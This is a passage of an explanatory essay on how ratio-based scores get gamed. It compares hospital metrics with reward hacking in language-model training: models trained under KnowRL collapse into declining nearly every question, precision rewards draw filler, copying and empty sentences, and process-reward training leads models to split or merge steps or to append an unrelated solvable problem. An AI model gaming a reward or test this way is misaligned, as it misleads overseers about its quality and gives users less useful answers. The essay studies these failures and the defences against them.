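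| 500 SimpleQA questions | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Attempted | 449 | 35 |
| Correct | 9 | 2 |
| Correct / attempted | 2.00% | 5.71% |

The score nearly tripled while the number of right answers fell from nine to two. Two right answers are weak evidence even for the weaker claim that the model had learned to pick the questions it could answer. A model with a 2% chance of answering each question correctly would get at least two out of 35 right about 15% of the time.

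Declining to answer may still have been right. The trained model gave 7 fewer right answers and 407 fewer wrong ones, and many users would accept that exchange. Their only mistake would be to think the higher score meant the model could answer more questions correctly.

The refusals follow from what KnowRL pays for. Its reward for correctness is +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If the model has a chance p of being right, an attempt earns on average

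2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

On average, an attempt earns less than the +1 for declining whenever p, the probability of a correct answer, is below 2/3. At an accuracy of 2%, an attempt earns an average of −0.94. The full reward also includes a term for correct formatting and one for factual reasoning in wrong answers. The factual reasoning term reduces the penalty for a failed attempt, which lowers the cutoff somewhat.

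A cutoff of two-thirds is defensible, and may even be too low for a question about a drug dose. But it means that a model that is right 60% of the time gets more reward by never answering, and in some training runs the model ended up doing so. Amatya and colleagues varied two things: whether the model first went through a "cold start", a round of supervised training on examples, and whether they used the settings in the KnowRL paper or those in its released code, where the learning rate is ten times higher.

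| Training run | Declined, first fifth of training | Declined, last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start, paper's settings | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| No cold start, paper's settings | 7.2% | 96.8% |
| Same, with an error in the factuality reward repaired | 7.4% | 98.3% |
| No cold start, code's settings | 65.2% | 100.0% |
| Cold start, code's settings | 0.9% | 98.4% |

Only one run avoided collapse, probably because the model declined just once in 500 responses and the lower learning rate gave those rare cases little effect. Declining would still have received a higher reward than answering, and the run's average reward stayed near −0.64, so a longer run might have collapsed too.

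In Scotland, practices excepted about 8% of patients under a payment that also favored exclusion, while four of these five runs ended with refusal rates above 96%. The difference is partly due to how exclusions are rewarded. A doctor gains nothing from another exception once the practice has passed the threshold, but KnowRL rewards every refusal. Doctors also have to record a permitted reason, may face an inspection and mostly want their patients to get better. A model in training has no such restraints unless the developer builds them into the reward.

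The doctors' case differs from KnowRL in another way. Their pay depended on the ratio itself, whereas KnowRL rewards refusals directly, with no count of attempts in the reward. The division by attempts happens only when someone evaluates the finished model. The runs therefore show how quickly a model can learn to leave cases out when it is rewarded for doing so, but they do not show what training on accuracy over attempted questions would do.

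If a model is scored by its accuracy on the questions it attempts, it would gain by declining any question on which its chance of being right was below its current accuracy. An answer scored by the share of its claims that are correct gains in the same way by dropping its weakest claims. But the model would have to know which questions it was likely to get wrong. It also lacks an option open to British general practices, which can exclude a patient from a treatment target and still have that patient counted if the target is met.

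### Coverage beside accuracy

Coverage is the share of questions a model attempts. Multiplying it by the model's accuracy on those questions gives the share of all questions the model gets right. For the released KnowRL model, this share is 0.4% (5.71% × 7.0%), down from 1.8% before training. Fleetcroft and colleagues used the same method to calculate the share of patients treated from a practice's reported score and its exception rate.

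Amatya and colleagues also trained all five methods on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reported coverage for each. Per 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the results were:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right / attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 154 | 812 | 18.1% | 5.7% |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| FactAlign | 32 | 155 | 813 | 17.1% | 5.4% |
| KnowRL | 32 | 146 | 822 | 18.0% | 5.4% |
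| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 8.9% | 6.6% |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

KnowRL barely changed this model's refusals, which shows how much the outcome depends on the starting model and the training run. FLAME has the highest accuracy over attempted questions, which rose from 18.1% to 21.5% because the model gave 2 fewer right answers and 37 fewer wrong ones. A reader who saw only that rise might think the model had learned some facts, and one who saw only the number of right answers would miss the drop in wrong answers, which could be worth having.

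The F-score, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, can still reward answers that are probably wrong. With C right answers, A attempts and n questions, it equals 2C/(n + A). One more attempt with probability p of being right adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever p is more than half of the current F-score. The untrained model therefore gains by answering whenever it has at least a 2.9% chance of being right. FactGRPO has the highest F-score in the table, with 534 wrong answers.

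Each way of scoring therefore sets a different threshold for answering. If the score is right answers over all questions, guessing never lowers it. When the untrained model has a 10% chance of getting a question right, it should guess under the F-score but decline under accuracy on attempted questions, where the cutoff is 18.1%, or under KnowRL's reward. Publishing the counts of right, wrong and declined answers lets readers apply their own penalty for wrong answers.

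Of the original papers on the five methods, three used measures resembling precision, one gave credit for refusals and one left refusals out of the denominator. The choice of measure also matters for long answers. VeriScore, a program that checks a response's claims against web searches, finds no claims in some responses, and Amatya and colleagues gave those a precision of zero. On one set of factual prompts, the model trained with FAITH, which mostly replied in a word or two, had an average precision of 10.1%. Excluding the responses without claims raised it to 78.1%.

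## Adding easy items: claims, filler and diluted case mix

A score can also rise when easy cases are added to the count. Sepsis, in which an infection makes organs fail, is a well-documented example. In American hospitals' billing claims, sepsis became 10.3% more common each year between 2009 and 2014, while the death rate among sepsis patients fell by 7.0% a year. If doctors and billing staff had started labeling milder cases as sepsis, the death rate would have fallen even if no patient's chances had improved.

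Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, checked the claims against clinical records from 7.8 million hospital stays. Whatever the diagnosis, they counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital took a blood culture, gave antibiotics for at least four days (fewer if the patient died sooner) and recorded a sign of organ failure, such as the start of mechanical ventilation.

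| Change per year, 2009–2014 | Billing codes | Clinical definition | Clinical definition plus lactate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases per hospital stay | +10.3% | +0.6% | +3.5% |
| Deaths in hospital per case | −7.0% | −3.3% | −5.0% |
| Deaths or discharges to hospice per case | −4.5% | −1.3% | −2.0% |

The changes of +0.6% and −1.3% are too small to distinguish from zero, so there was no detectable increase in sepsis by the clinical definition. Fewer patients died in hospital, but more went to hospices, and the combined rate of the two outcomes did not detectably improve. Rhee and colleagues think the billing codes showed different trends probably because hospitals got better at recognizing sepsis, including milder cases.

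Over five years, the changes in the billing codes compound to 63% more cases and a 30% lower death rate. Deaths among patients with the diagnosis therefore rose by about 14% relative to all hospital stays.

The last column of the table shows that a fixed definition can still pick up different cases over time. Lactate levels in the blood are often high in sepsis, and doctors were ordering lactate tests more often each year. A definition that counted high lactate as organ failure therefore picked up more cases, and less severe ones. The researchers had expected this and left lactate out of their main analysis.

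*Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* (Rhee, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) reported that the threshold for a diagnosis fell at two Boston hospitals. Among patients with a billing code for acute kidney failure, the average rise in creatinine, which builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, was 1.99 mg/dL in 2005 and 1.49 mg/dL in 2013.

Over the same years, stays with a suspected infection and a code for any organ failure rose from 575 to 885 per 10,000, and their death rate fell from 17.9% to 14.7%. The 310 extra stays added about 27 deaths, a rate of 8.8%, which is about half the original rate. When the researchers identified organ failure from clinical measurements instead, the death rate fell only from 14.1% to 13.8%.

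Neither study suggests that hospitals were trying to improve their death rates. In 2007, Medicare began tying payment to the severity of illness, which gave hospitals a financial reason to record more organ failure. Rhee and Klompas also point to campaigns for earlier recognition of sepsis, and to how much discretion doctors have in diagnosing it. Coding can also drift the other way. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* reports that coded sepsis there fell by 2.9% to 4.0% a year between 2009 and 2018, depending on the codes used, while sepsis by a clinical definition rose by 2.8% a year.

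### How to compute factual precision

A language model can dilute its errors in the same way when its score is factual precision, the share of its claims that evidence supports. Programs such as VeriScore compute this in three steps:

1. A language model reads the response and lists the separate claims that evidence could confirm. "Bellevue is a public hospital in Manhattan, founded in 1736" contains three.
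2. The program searches the web for each claim, and a model decides whether the results support it.
3. The program divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims. If the evidence supports two of the three, precision is 67%.

None of these steps checks whether a claim answers the question, and a repeated claim can be counted more than once. Amatya and colleagues found a response in which VeriScore counted the statements that a woman was "a community leader" and "an community leader" as two supported claims.

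The program also marks a claim as unsupported when it finds no evidence, even if the claim is true. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand. Among the claims they agreed on, VeriScore had correctly judged 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. True but obscure claims may therefore count as errors, which further rewards a model for sticking to well-known facts.

### Saying less or adding safe claims

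A model rewarded for precision, the share of its claims that are correct, can raise its score by leaving out doubtful claims, which shortens its answers, or by adding claims that are almost certainly right, which lengthens them. Both work because a ratio rises when a below-average item is removed or an above-average one is added.

Whether it is easier to raise precision by adding claims or by cutting them depends partly on the starting level. At 45% precision, adding almost any commonplace statement will raise the score, while at 90% cutting is easier. It also matters whether anything keeps the model on topic, because a model that can write about any subject has an almost unlimited supply of safe claims.

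Under the plain ratio, one safe claim is enough for a perfect score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta, used a slightly different ratio:

S / (T + 1)

S is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims. Chen and colleagues added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero when a response contains no claims, but it also rewards responses for making more claims. A response whose claims are all supported scores 0.50 with one claim, 0.91 with ten and 0.98 with 50. The 1 has the same effect as adding one unsupported claim to every response, which further claims then dilute. More generally, a response with precision P scores P·T/(T + 1), so at equal precision the response with more claims scores higher.

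This bonus for length is large only for very short answers. At 45% precision, going from 45 claims to 90 raises the score only from 0.440 to 0.445. The extra 1 should stop a model from answering in a single sentence, but it gives little reason to lengthen an answer that is already long.

### Meta's experiment

Chen and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose answers averaged 45.0% precision over six sets of factual questions. They first sampled ten of the model's answers to each question and trained it on the most precise one. This raised precision to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5, probably because the most precise of ten answers is often short.

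They then ran reinforcement learning, which had been impractical with VeriScore because checking one response took about two minutes. By running the searches and checks in parallel, they reduced this to less than five seconds. Responses in the wrong format got a reward of −1, and all others got

S/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + S) + μ·W

The middle term rewards detail, measured as the number of supported claims. W, meant to capture relevance and general quality, is 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The original model was also the judge during training. The weight λ sets how much detail counts, and μ sets how much W counts.

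The researchers added the relevance term because of answers they saw in early runs. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had no details of his work, and then stated many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise, but almost none of it was about Wildes.

To see what each term did, Chen and colleagues trained the model with different combinations. GPT-4o, a stronger model, then judged how often the new answers beat the original model's:

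| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

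Training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o chose the original model's answers more often than not. The trained model dropped doubtful claims and added safe ones. Based on the average counts in the table, roughly three-quarters of the gain came from fewer unsupported claims and the rest from more supported ones.

The rise in supported claims is surprising, since earlier attempts to train for precision had usually produced shorter, less detailed answers. The extra 1 in the denominator partly explains the rise, because it removed the advantage of a one-claim answer, but it has little effect on answers with 40 claims. The low starting precision probably mattered more, since adding any claim that was more likely right than wrong would have raised the score.

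Adding a small reward for detail also increased precision, which Chen and colleagues call counterintuitive. The increase makes sense if the added claims were filler. Compared with the precision-only run, the average answer gained 8.3 supported claims and 0.4 unsupported ones, so about 95% of the net addition was supported. The researchers found more general statements in the answers that were true but less relevant to the question. The win rate fell to 36.9%.

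With the relevance term in place, extra detail was much harder to get right, because a model that has to stay on the subject can't choose its safest facts from everything it knows. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones, so only 71% of the added claims were supported.

Even so, the heavier weight on detail brought the gaming back, probably because the model gained more reward from added detail than it lost from a lower win rate. Going from 29.0 to 44.2 supported claims adds about 0.04 to the reward when λ is 0.1. The win rate fell by 8.7 points at the same time. With μ at 0.1, this would lower the reward by about 0.009, less than a quarter of that gain, if the judge used in training agreed with GPT-4o.

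Chen and colleagues chose the version with precision and relevance as their main model. In its answer about Bellevue Hospital, the original model had given a founder, several dates and a figure for annual emergency visits, many of them wrong. The trained model left most of these out, but it still padded its answer by giving the hospital's address twice and noting that Bellevue, "like many healthcare facilities", played a critical role in the response to COVID-19.

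No people rated the answers or checked the claims in this study. The researchers used different models for training and evaluation, which reduces the risk that the policy merely learned the quirks of one checker. But both versions of VeriScore count irrelevant true claims the same way, so filler could show up only in the win rate.

### Five methods on the same model

The original papers had used different models, questions and measures, so Amatya and colleagues trained the same model with each of five methods, including Meta's, under the name FactGRPO. They tested every version on two sets of short questions and two sets of prompts that call for long answers. One long-answer set asked for biographies, and the other contained factual requests of many kinds.

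They then asked a language model which claims were relevant to the prompt, and recomputed precision without the irrelevant ones:

| Training | Supported claims per biography | Biographies: precision | Biographies: after filter | General requests: precision | General requests: after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
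| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

No method gave a general improvement over the untrained model, and only two gains on the long answers were statistically significant. FAITH's precision on biographies was higher after the filter, but its biographies averaged three words and less than one supported claim. FAITH had learned to answer briefly from its training examples, which were short answers to quiz-like questions, so a precision reward did not cause the short biographies. The result still shows that a biography can score well on precision while saying almost nothing.

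FactGRPO made the other gain, on a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims up to a fixed limit. After the filter, FactGRPO scored 0.342 on biographies, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. Even this gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised the limit from 20 claims to 23.

Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every version that wrote at length. These drops are upper bounds because the filter was too strict. On claims where the two human annotators agreed, they confirmed 99% of the filter's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones.

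The filter also changed whether FactGRPO or the untrained model scored higher. On general requests, FactGRPO was slightly ahead before the filter but behind after it, because it lost 15.3 points while the untrained model lost 12.7. On biographies, FactGRPO was slightly behind before the filter and ahead after it. It had more filler than the untrained model on general requests and less on biographies.

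Amatya and colleagues found filler, meaning supported but irrelevant claims, in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. This was the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers, where the highest was about 46%. Much of the filler was probably there before training for factuality, since the untrained model also lost precision under the filter. Measuring how much filler the training added would require the same count from before training.

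The stronger evidence against FactGRPO's reward is that it rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. The response to a prompt about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, contained a statement that the model had no information about him, a description of what garden designers do and the names of some famous ones. Its precision term was 0.93. The response to a prompt about a humorist named Shaolin described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

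Winning the relevance comparison adds only 0.1 to this reward. A biography with the untrained model's average precision of 35% would therefore earn less than 0.46 even if it won, about half as much as the answer on garden designers. These answers came from a first run without the relevance term, but a second run that included it behaved the same way.

The most likely reason the relevance term worked for Meta and not here is the amount of training. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 steps, 11% of the published number, and adjusted only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general requests, roughly a tenth of the published gains. The number of supported claims fell slightly, whereas in Meta's runs it rose. Most of that fall came in the supervised stage, before reinforcement learning began, and Meta's supervised stage had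 also lowered the number. The reproduction shows what FactGRPO's reward encourages, but it doesn't show what the full training would have done.

FactAlign has the best evidence of a real improvement. When Amatya and colleagues tested the model its developers had released, on a different base model and different questions, it made about as many claims as before (45 per answer versus 46). Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4, and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. Deleting claims would have lowered the total and padding would have raised it, but the counts alone cannot rule out that the model replaced some difficult claims with easy ones. When they used the method to retrain a smaller model, without some of the original data, the combined score got worse.

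### Repeated, copied and empty sentences

Repeating a claim already in the answer is often the safest way to add another. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to explain its answers, using a larger model's estimate of factual correctness as the reward. When asked whether a snow leopard can swim, the small model wrote twice that the snow leopard is a cat. When the researchers added a reward for varied wording, the model began leaving its explanations incomplete. The correctness reward did not divide by the number of claims, so this kind of filler can appear without a denominator if the reward measures truth and ignores usefulness.

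Copying is another safe option for models that answer questions from supplied passages. A common reward for these models is the share of their sentences that the passages support, and a copied sentence is almost certain to count as supported. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that the sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied.

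If the passages support a share s_c of copied sentences and a share s_a of the model's own, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, then

reward = s_a + ρ·(s_c − s_a)

The model can raise its reward by copying more (a larger ρ) without making its own sentences any more reliable. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, both alone and with two common defenses, and tested it on a set of open-ended questions:

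| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Match with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Share of supported sentences | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

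With no defense, the model ended up writing roughly one sentence, most of it copied. With the drift penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. The copying penalty curbed copying, but the model switched to refusals and to sentences so empty that they needed no passage to support them.

Meta's answers gained supported claims under a similar reward, while those from Pham and colleagues' model shrank by four-fifths. The marginal rule explains the difference. Meta's model started at 45.0% precision, while Pham and colleagues' started at 87.1%, so new sentences were rarely safe enough to raise its score. Pham and colleagues' ratio also lacked the extra 1, so a single supported sentence earned the full reward. The experiments differed in other ways, including the use of source passages, and no one has varied the starting precision and the extra 1 separately.

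Pham and colleagues use two simple tests to catch these sentences:

- **Copying:** a sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words fall within exact matches of five or more words with the passages.
- **Emptiness:** the checker sees only the question, without the passages. If it still judges the sentence supported, the sentence adds nothing. "The song was released" fails this test when the question is about a song.

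The paper's method, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives credit only to sentences that pass both tests and that the passages support. GRPO, the usual algorithm, reinforces or discourages all the sentences in an answer together, based on the answer's overall score. In samples from the untrained models, among the sentences it would have either reinforced or discouraged, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of copied sentences and 75.5% of well-supported original ones. Authored-Sentence Credit instead compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, so a copied or empty sentence always ranks last.

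Across four models and five sets of questions, the median error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences they wrote themselves rose by 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals declined in every combination of model and question set. The share of supported sentences, which was the original reward, averaged 90.6%, compared with 92.7% from ordinary training with a drift penalty. Yet two language-model judges rated the new answers about as good as the untrained models' answers and preferred them to those from ordinary training. Human annotators did the same in a smaller comparison.

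Both tests are needed. On Qwen3.5-9B, removing the copying test raised the share of copied words from 22.2% to 33.3%. Removing the emptiness test raised the share of empty sentences from 13.3% to 19.1% and doubled the error rate on a set of expert-written questions.

The copying test detects only matching words, so a close paraphrase counts as original. Pham and colleagues checked for this and found that the trained models' answers had fewer near-copies than the untrained models' answers in 17 of 20 cases. But the trained models also refused less often when the passages did not contain the answer, and on those questions the judge preferred the untrained model's refusal.

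## Redrawing the unit: reasoning steps and hospital stays

The scored party can also raise a ratio without adding or removing anything, by changing where one unit ends and the next begins. For example, a solution to a mathematics problem might have four steps, three of them correct, and be scored by the share of correct steps. The table shows different ways to divide this solution into steps.

| Division | Right steps / all steps |
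|---|---|
| As written | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Each right step cut in two | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Wrong step cut in three, with the error in one piece | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Everything in one step, and the judge finds the error | 0/1 = 0 |
| Everything in one step, and the judge misses the error | 1/1 = 1 |

Splitting each correct step into ten would give a score of 30/31, or 0.97, even though the error would remain. Merging all the steps into one would raise the score on average only if the judge missed the error more than 75% of the time.

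### Hospital stays that do not count

Since October 2012, Medicare, the American public insurer for people over 65, has cut payments to hospitals where more patients than expected return within 30 days of leaving. Congress created this program, the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, in March 2010. It first covered patients treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia.

The readmission rate divides returns by discharges, and both counts include only inpatient stays. A patient kept "under observation" may lie in the same ward and see the same doctors as an inpatient, but Medicare pays for the stay as outpatient care. Sheehy, Locke and colleagues (2023) explain in *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* that a return counts only if the hospital billed both stays as inpatient. Nearly one in five returns for the targeted conditions therefore go uncounted.

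Suppose 100 patients leave a hospital and 22 come back. If the hospital classifies two of those 22 returns as observation stays, its readmission rate falls from 22% to 20%. Classifying ten of the original 100 stays as observation would remove those patients from the denominator and their returns from the numerator, so the rate would fall only if more than 22% of the ten came back. Observation patients usually return less often than inpatients, so a hospital would generally gain by reclassifying returns but not first stays.

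Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, recalculated the rates from 8.9 million stays. They compared the 15 months before the law with the period after penalties began, up to the end of 2015:

| Change in 30-day returns, percentage points | Targeted conditions | Other conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient returns after inpatient stays (the official measure) | −1.48 | −1.13 | −0.35 |
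| Inpatient or observation returns after inpatient stays | −0.72 | −0.42 | −0.31 |
| Inpatient returns or observation returns after either kind of stay | −0.66 | −0.76 | +0.10 |

Counting observation stays as returns to the hospital halves the improvement for the targeted conditions. Many of the patients who had apparently stopped returning were still coming back, but hospitals recorded their visits as observation stays.

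Sabbatini and colleagues also report that the program's effect, the difference between targeted and other conditions, disappears once observation stays count in both the numerator and the denominator. The table suggests a different reason, which is that the mix of stays changed and this largely erased the difference. For the other conditions, the return rate fell by 0.42 points after inpatient stays and by 0.12 after observation stays, but by 0.76 for the two together. The combined fall is larger because observation stays, after which only about 14% of patients returned, grew from 14% to 21% of the total. That growth accounts for about half of the 0.76.

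### Whether hospitals did it on purpose

Most studies that looked for deliberate relabeling found little. Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues (2016), in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, followed 3,387 hospitals from 2007 to 2015. Readmissions for the targeted conditions fell from 21.5% to 17.8%, while the share of patients who returned under observation rose from 2.6% to 4.7%. But observation use was already rising before the law. After it passed, the monthly decline in readmissions sped up by 0.086 percentage points, while the monthly rise in observation stays sped up by only 0.005. Hospitals that increased observation use the most did not cut readmissions more than others (the correlation was −0.03).

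*Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023), by the same team as Sabbatini's study, covers first stays as well as returns. The share of stays under observation rose from 2.2% to 4.0% for the targeted conditions and from 4.2% to 5.8% for others. After penalties began, the share grew 0.02 percentage points a month faster for the targeted conditions, or about half a point over two years.

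The payments help explain why. Relabeling a stay can cut what Medicare pays for it by more than 75%, while the average penalty in 2018 was $217,000 per hospital, or 0.64% of its Medicare patient revenue. Avoiding audits gave hospitals a stronger reason to use observation. Medicare's auditors were challenging short inpatient stays that they thought hospitals should have billed as observation, and in 2013 they identified $3.65 billion in overpayments. By comparison, readmission penalties came to $521 million in 2022. The audits covered all conditions, which fits the similar growth in both groups.

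This argument is strongest against large-scale relabeling. A hospital just above the penalty threshold might still gain by relabeling a few returns, and national averages would hardly show it.

*The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Albritton, Belnap and Savitz, 2017) used a sharper test, comparing patients who returned just before and just after the 30-day cutoff. These patients should be much alike, but only returns by day 30 count against the hospital. Across 19,815 observation stays after heart failure, the length of stay did not change at the cutoff. At hospitals that had escaped penalties, stays just before the cutoff were about an hour longer, but this result disappeared under other statistical models. As a check on their method, the researchers also looked for a jump in the number of observation stays or readmissions at the cutoff and found none. This is better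 evidence against relabeling than the lengths of stay, because relabeling should have produced extra observation stays before day 31.

Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019) are more suspicious in *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions*. Between 2012 and 2015, readmissions for the targeted conditions fell by 0.023 per 100 discharges each month, while returns for observation rose by 0.022 and emergency visits that did not lead to a hospital stay rose by 0.023, so total returns went up. They suggest that hospitals were working harder to treat returning patients without admitting them. They had no comparison group of untargeted conditions, so they cannot separate the effect of the penalties from the effect of the audits or of patients coming back less ill.

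Hospitals probably did not relabel many patients to avoid penalties, but the official rate still exaggerated the improvement. The measure's definition has not changed. *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025) found that 27% of returns in one Wisconsin hospital network between 2015 and 2023 were emergency or observation visits, which the program does not count.

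### Process reward models

Some training rewards depend on how many steps a language model writes. The model can start a new step freely, whereas a hospital that relabels a stay loses most of its payment for it.

These rewards come from process reward models, which score each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score. With step scores, a developer can reward sound reasoning in a solution that fails at the end and penalize the step where it went wrong. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, define a process reward model as a function that splits a response into consecutive pieces and assigns a reward to each.

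A program can split the reasoning into steps by rule, for example at points where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain. Often, though, the developer has the policy mark its own steps, which gives it control over how many there are.

### ScalePRM: splitting steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, built a process reward model without an answer key. A language model checked each training solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was right. They then used the reward model to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that wrote each step between tags. One version of the reward was

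0.4 · (k/n) + 0.6 · y

where n is the number of steps, k is the number the reward model marks as right, and y is 1 if it judges the final answer right and 0 if not.

Reward and step count rose together throughout training. On one problem about number bases, the model's solution had 19 steps after 80 rounds of training and 39 after 270, and both solutions reached the right answer. Some of the added steps were filler, such as the opening "First, we need to understand the problem and the notation used". Others came from splitting steps, as when the longer solution took nine steps to convert two numbers that the earlier one had converted in two steps.

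The longer solution also wrongly listed 14 among the divisors greater than 16, then discarded it two steps later. One step marked wrong lowers the reward by 0.4/39, or about 0.010, in a 39-step solution and by about twice as much in a 19-step one.

GRPO, the training algorithm used here, magnifies even a 0.01 difference in reward. It takes each solution's reward, subtracts the average for the 16 solutions sampled for that problem, and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. If all 16 get the same verdict, their rewards differ only because of the step share. When half score 0.98 and half 0.99, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half were wrong and half right.

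Long solutions also seem to have made the reward model less accurate. Another version, Selective Advantage, did not use a share of steps. It kept the verdict-based advantage only for right steps in well-scored solutions and wrong steps in poorly scored ones. Without a penalty on steps, their number still grew throughout training. Rahman and colleagues explain that the reward model marked few steps as wrong in long solutions, so most of a failed solution went unpunished.

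Of the four rewards compared, the one that included the step share gave the lowest accuracy across three sets of test problems. Accuracy was 41.1% with the verdict alone and 44.0% with Selective Advantage. Two of the three sets have only 30 problems each, so a 3-point gap is weak evidence that one reward is better, but the change in step counts is clearer.

Even the reward model's grade depended on where a solution ended. Before Rahman and colleagues required exactly one final answer with nothing after it, models learned to append an unrelated problem that they could solve. The reward model graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the assigned problems fell to nearly zero.

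### ScalePRM: merging steps

The fourth reward had the opposite effect. It gave each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution, and made up 20% of the advantage. Without a penalty to prevent it, the model eventually put its whole solution inside a single pair of tags.

Rahman and colleagues explain that a single right step earns 1/1, while several right steps earn only a fraction each. That can't be the whole explanation, because ten steps earning a tenth each also add up to 1. The rest comes from the advantage calculation, which subtracts the average score of all steps in all sampled solutions from each step's score, then adds up the results within each solution.

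Suppose one solution has a single right step, worth 1, and another has nine right steps, worth 1/9 each. The ten steps average 0.2. After the method subtracts this average, but before it rescales the scores, the single step scores 0.8 and the nine steps total 9 × (1/9 − 0.2) = −0.8. Both solutions are entirely right, but the method rewards the short one and punishes the long one. Whenever the average is positive, subtracting it from every step lowers a solution's total more the more steps it has.

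Merging also hid errors. The reward model still split the single block into its own steps, but it usually marked the first step correct, and the formula counted only one step.

### PURE: adding up the steps

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained the same small mathematics model using a process reward model trained on human labels. Their method, PURE, treats a blank line as the end of a step.

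They first tested the usual approach in reinforcement learning, which adds up the step scores. A sum has no denominator, so every extra step with a positive score raises it. Planning steps scored well, while solving steps risked a mistake and a negative score, so the model learned to plan without solving. When asked to compute a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven headed steps about which identities to use and never calculated anything. Training collapsed at round 25, and by round 80 average accuracy on five tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

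Cheng and colleagues also found the per-step penalty that explains ScalePRM's single-step responses. When they subtracted the average step score of the other responses from each step's score, two responses with equal totals got different advantages if one had more steps. The model stopped leaving blank lines and wrote one enormous step. In the paper's example, the whole solution to a triangle problem is a single block that gives √545 instead of the correct answer, 30. The researchers switched to a baseline that uses the maximum allowed length as a fixed denominator, so it does not depend on the number of steps.

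### Taking the minimum

PURE's main change is to score a solution by its worst step. It multiplies each step's score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with the weights in a solution adding up to 1, and then sums the weighted scores. With T set to 0.1, a step that scores 0.5 above the worst one gets less than 1% of the worst step's weight, so the sum is close to the lowest step score.

The table compares three ways of combining step scores, starting from a solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7:

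| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 1.8 | 0.45 | −0.6 |
| Two safe steps added, at 0.9 each | 3.6 | 0.60 | −0.6 |
| Worst step left out | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| One safe step and nothing else | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

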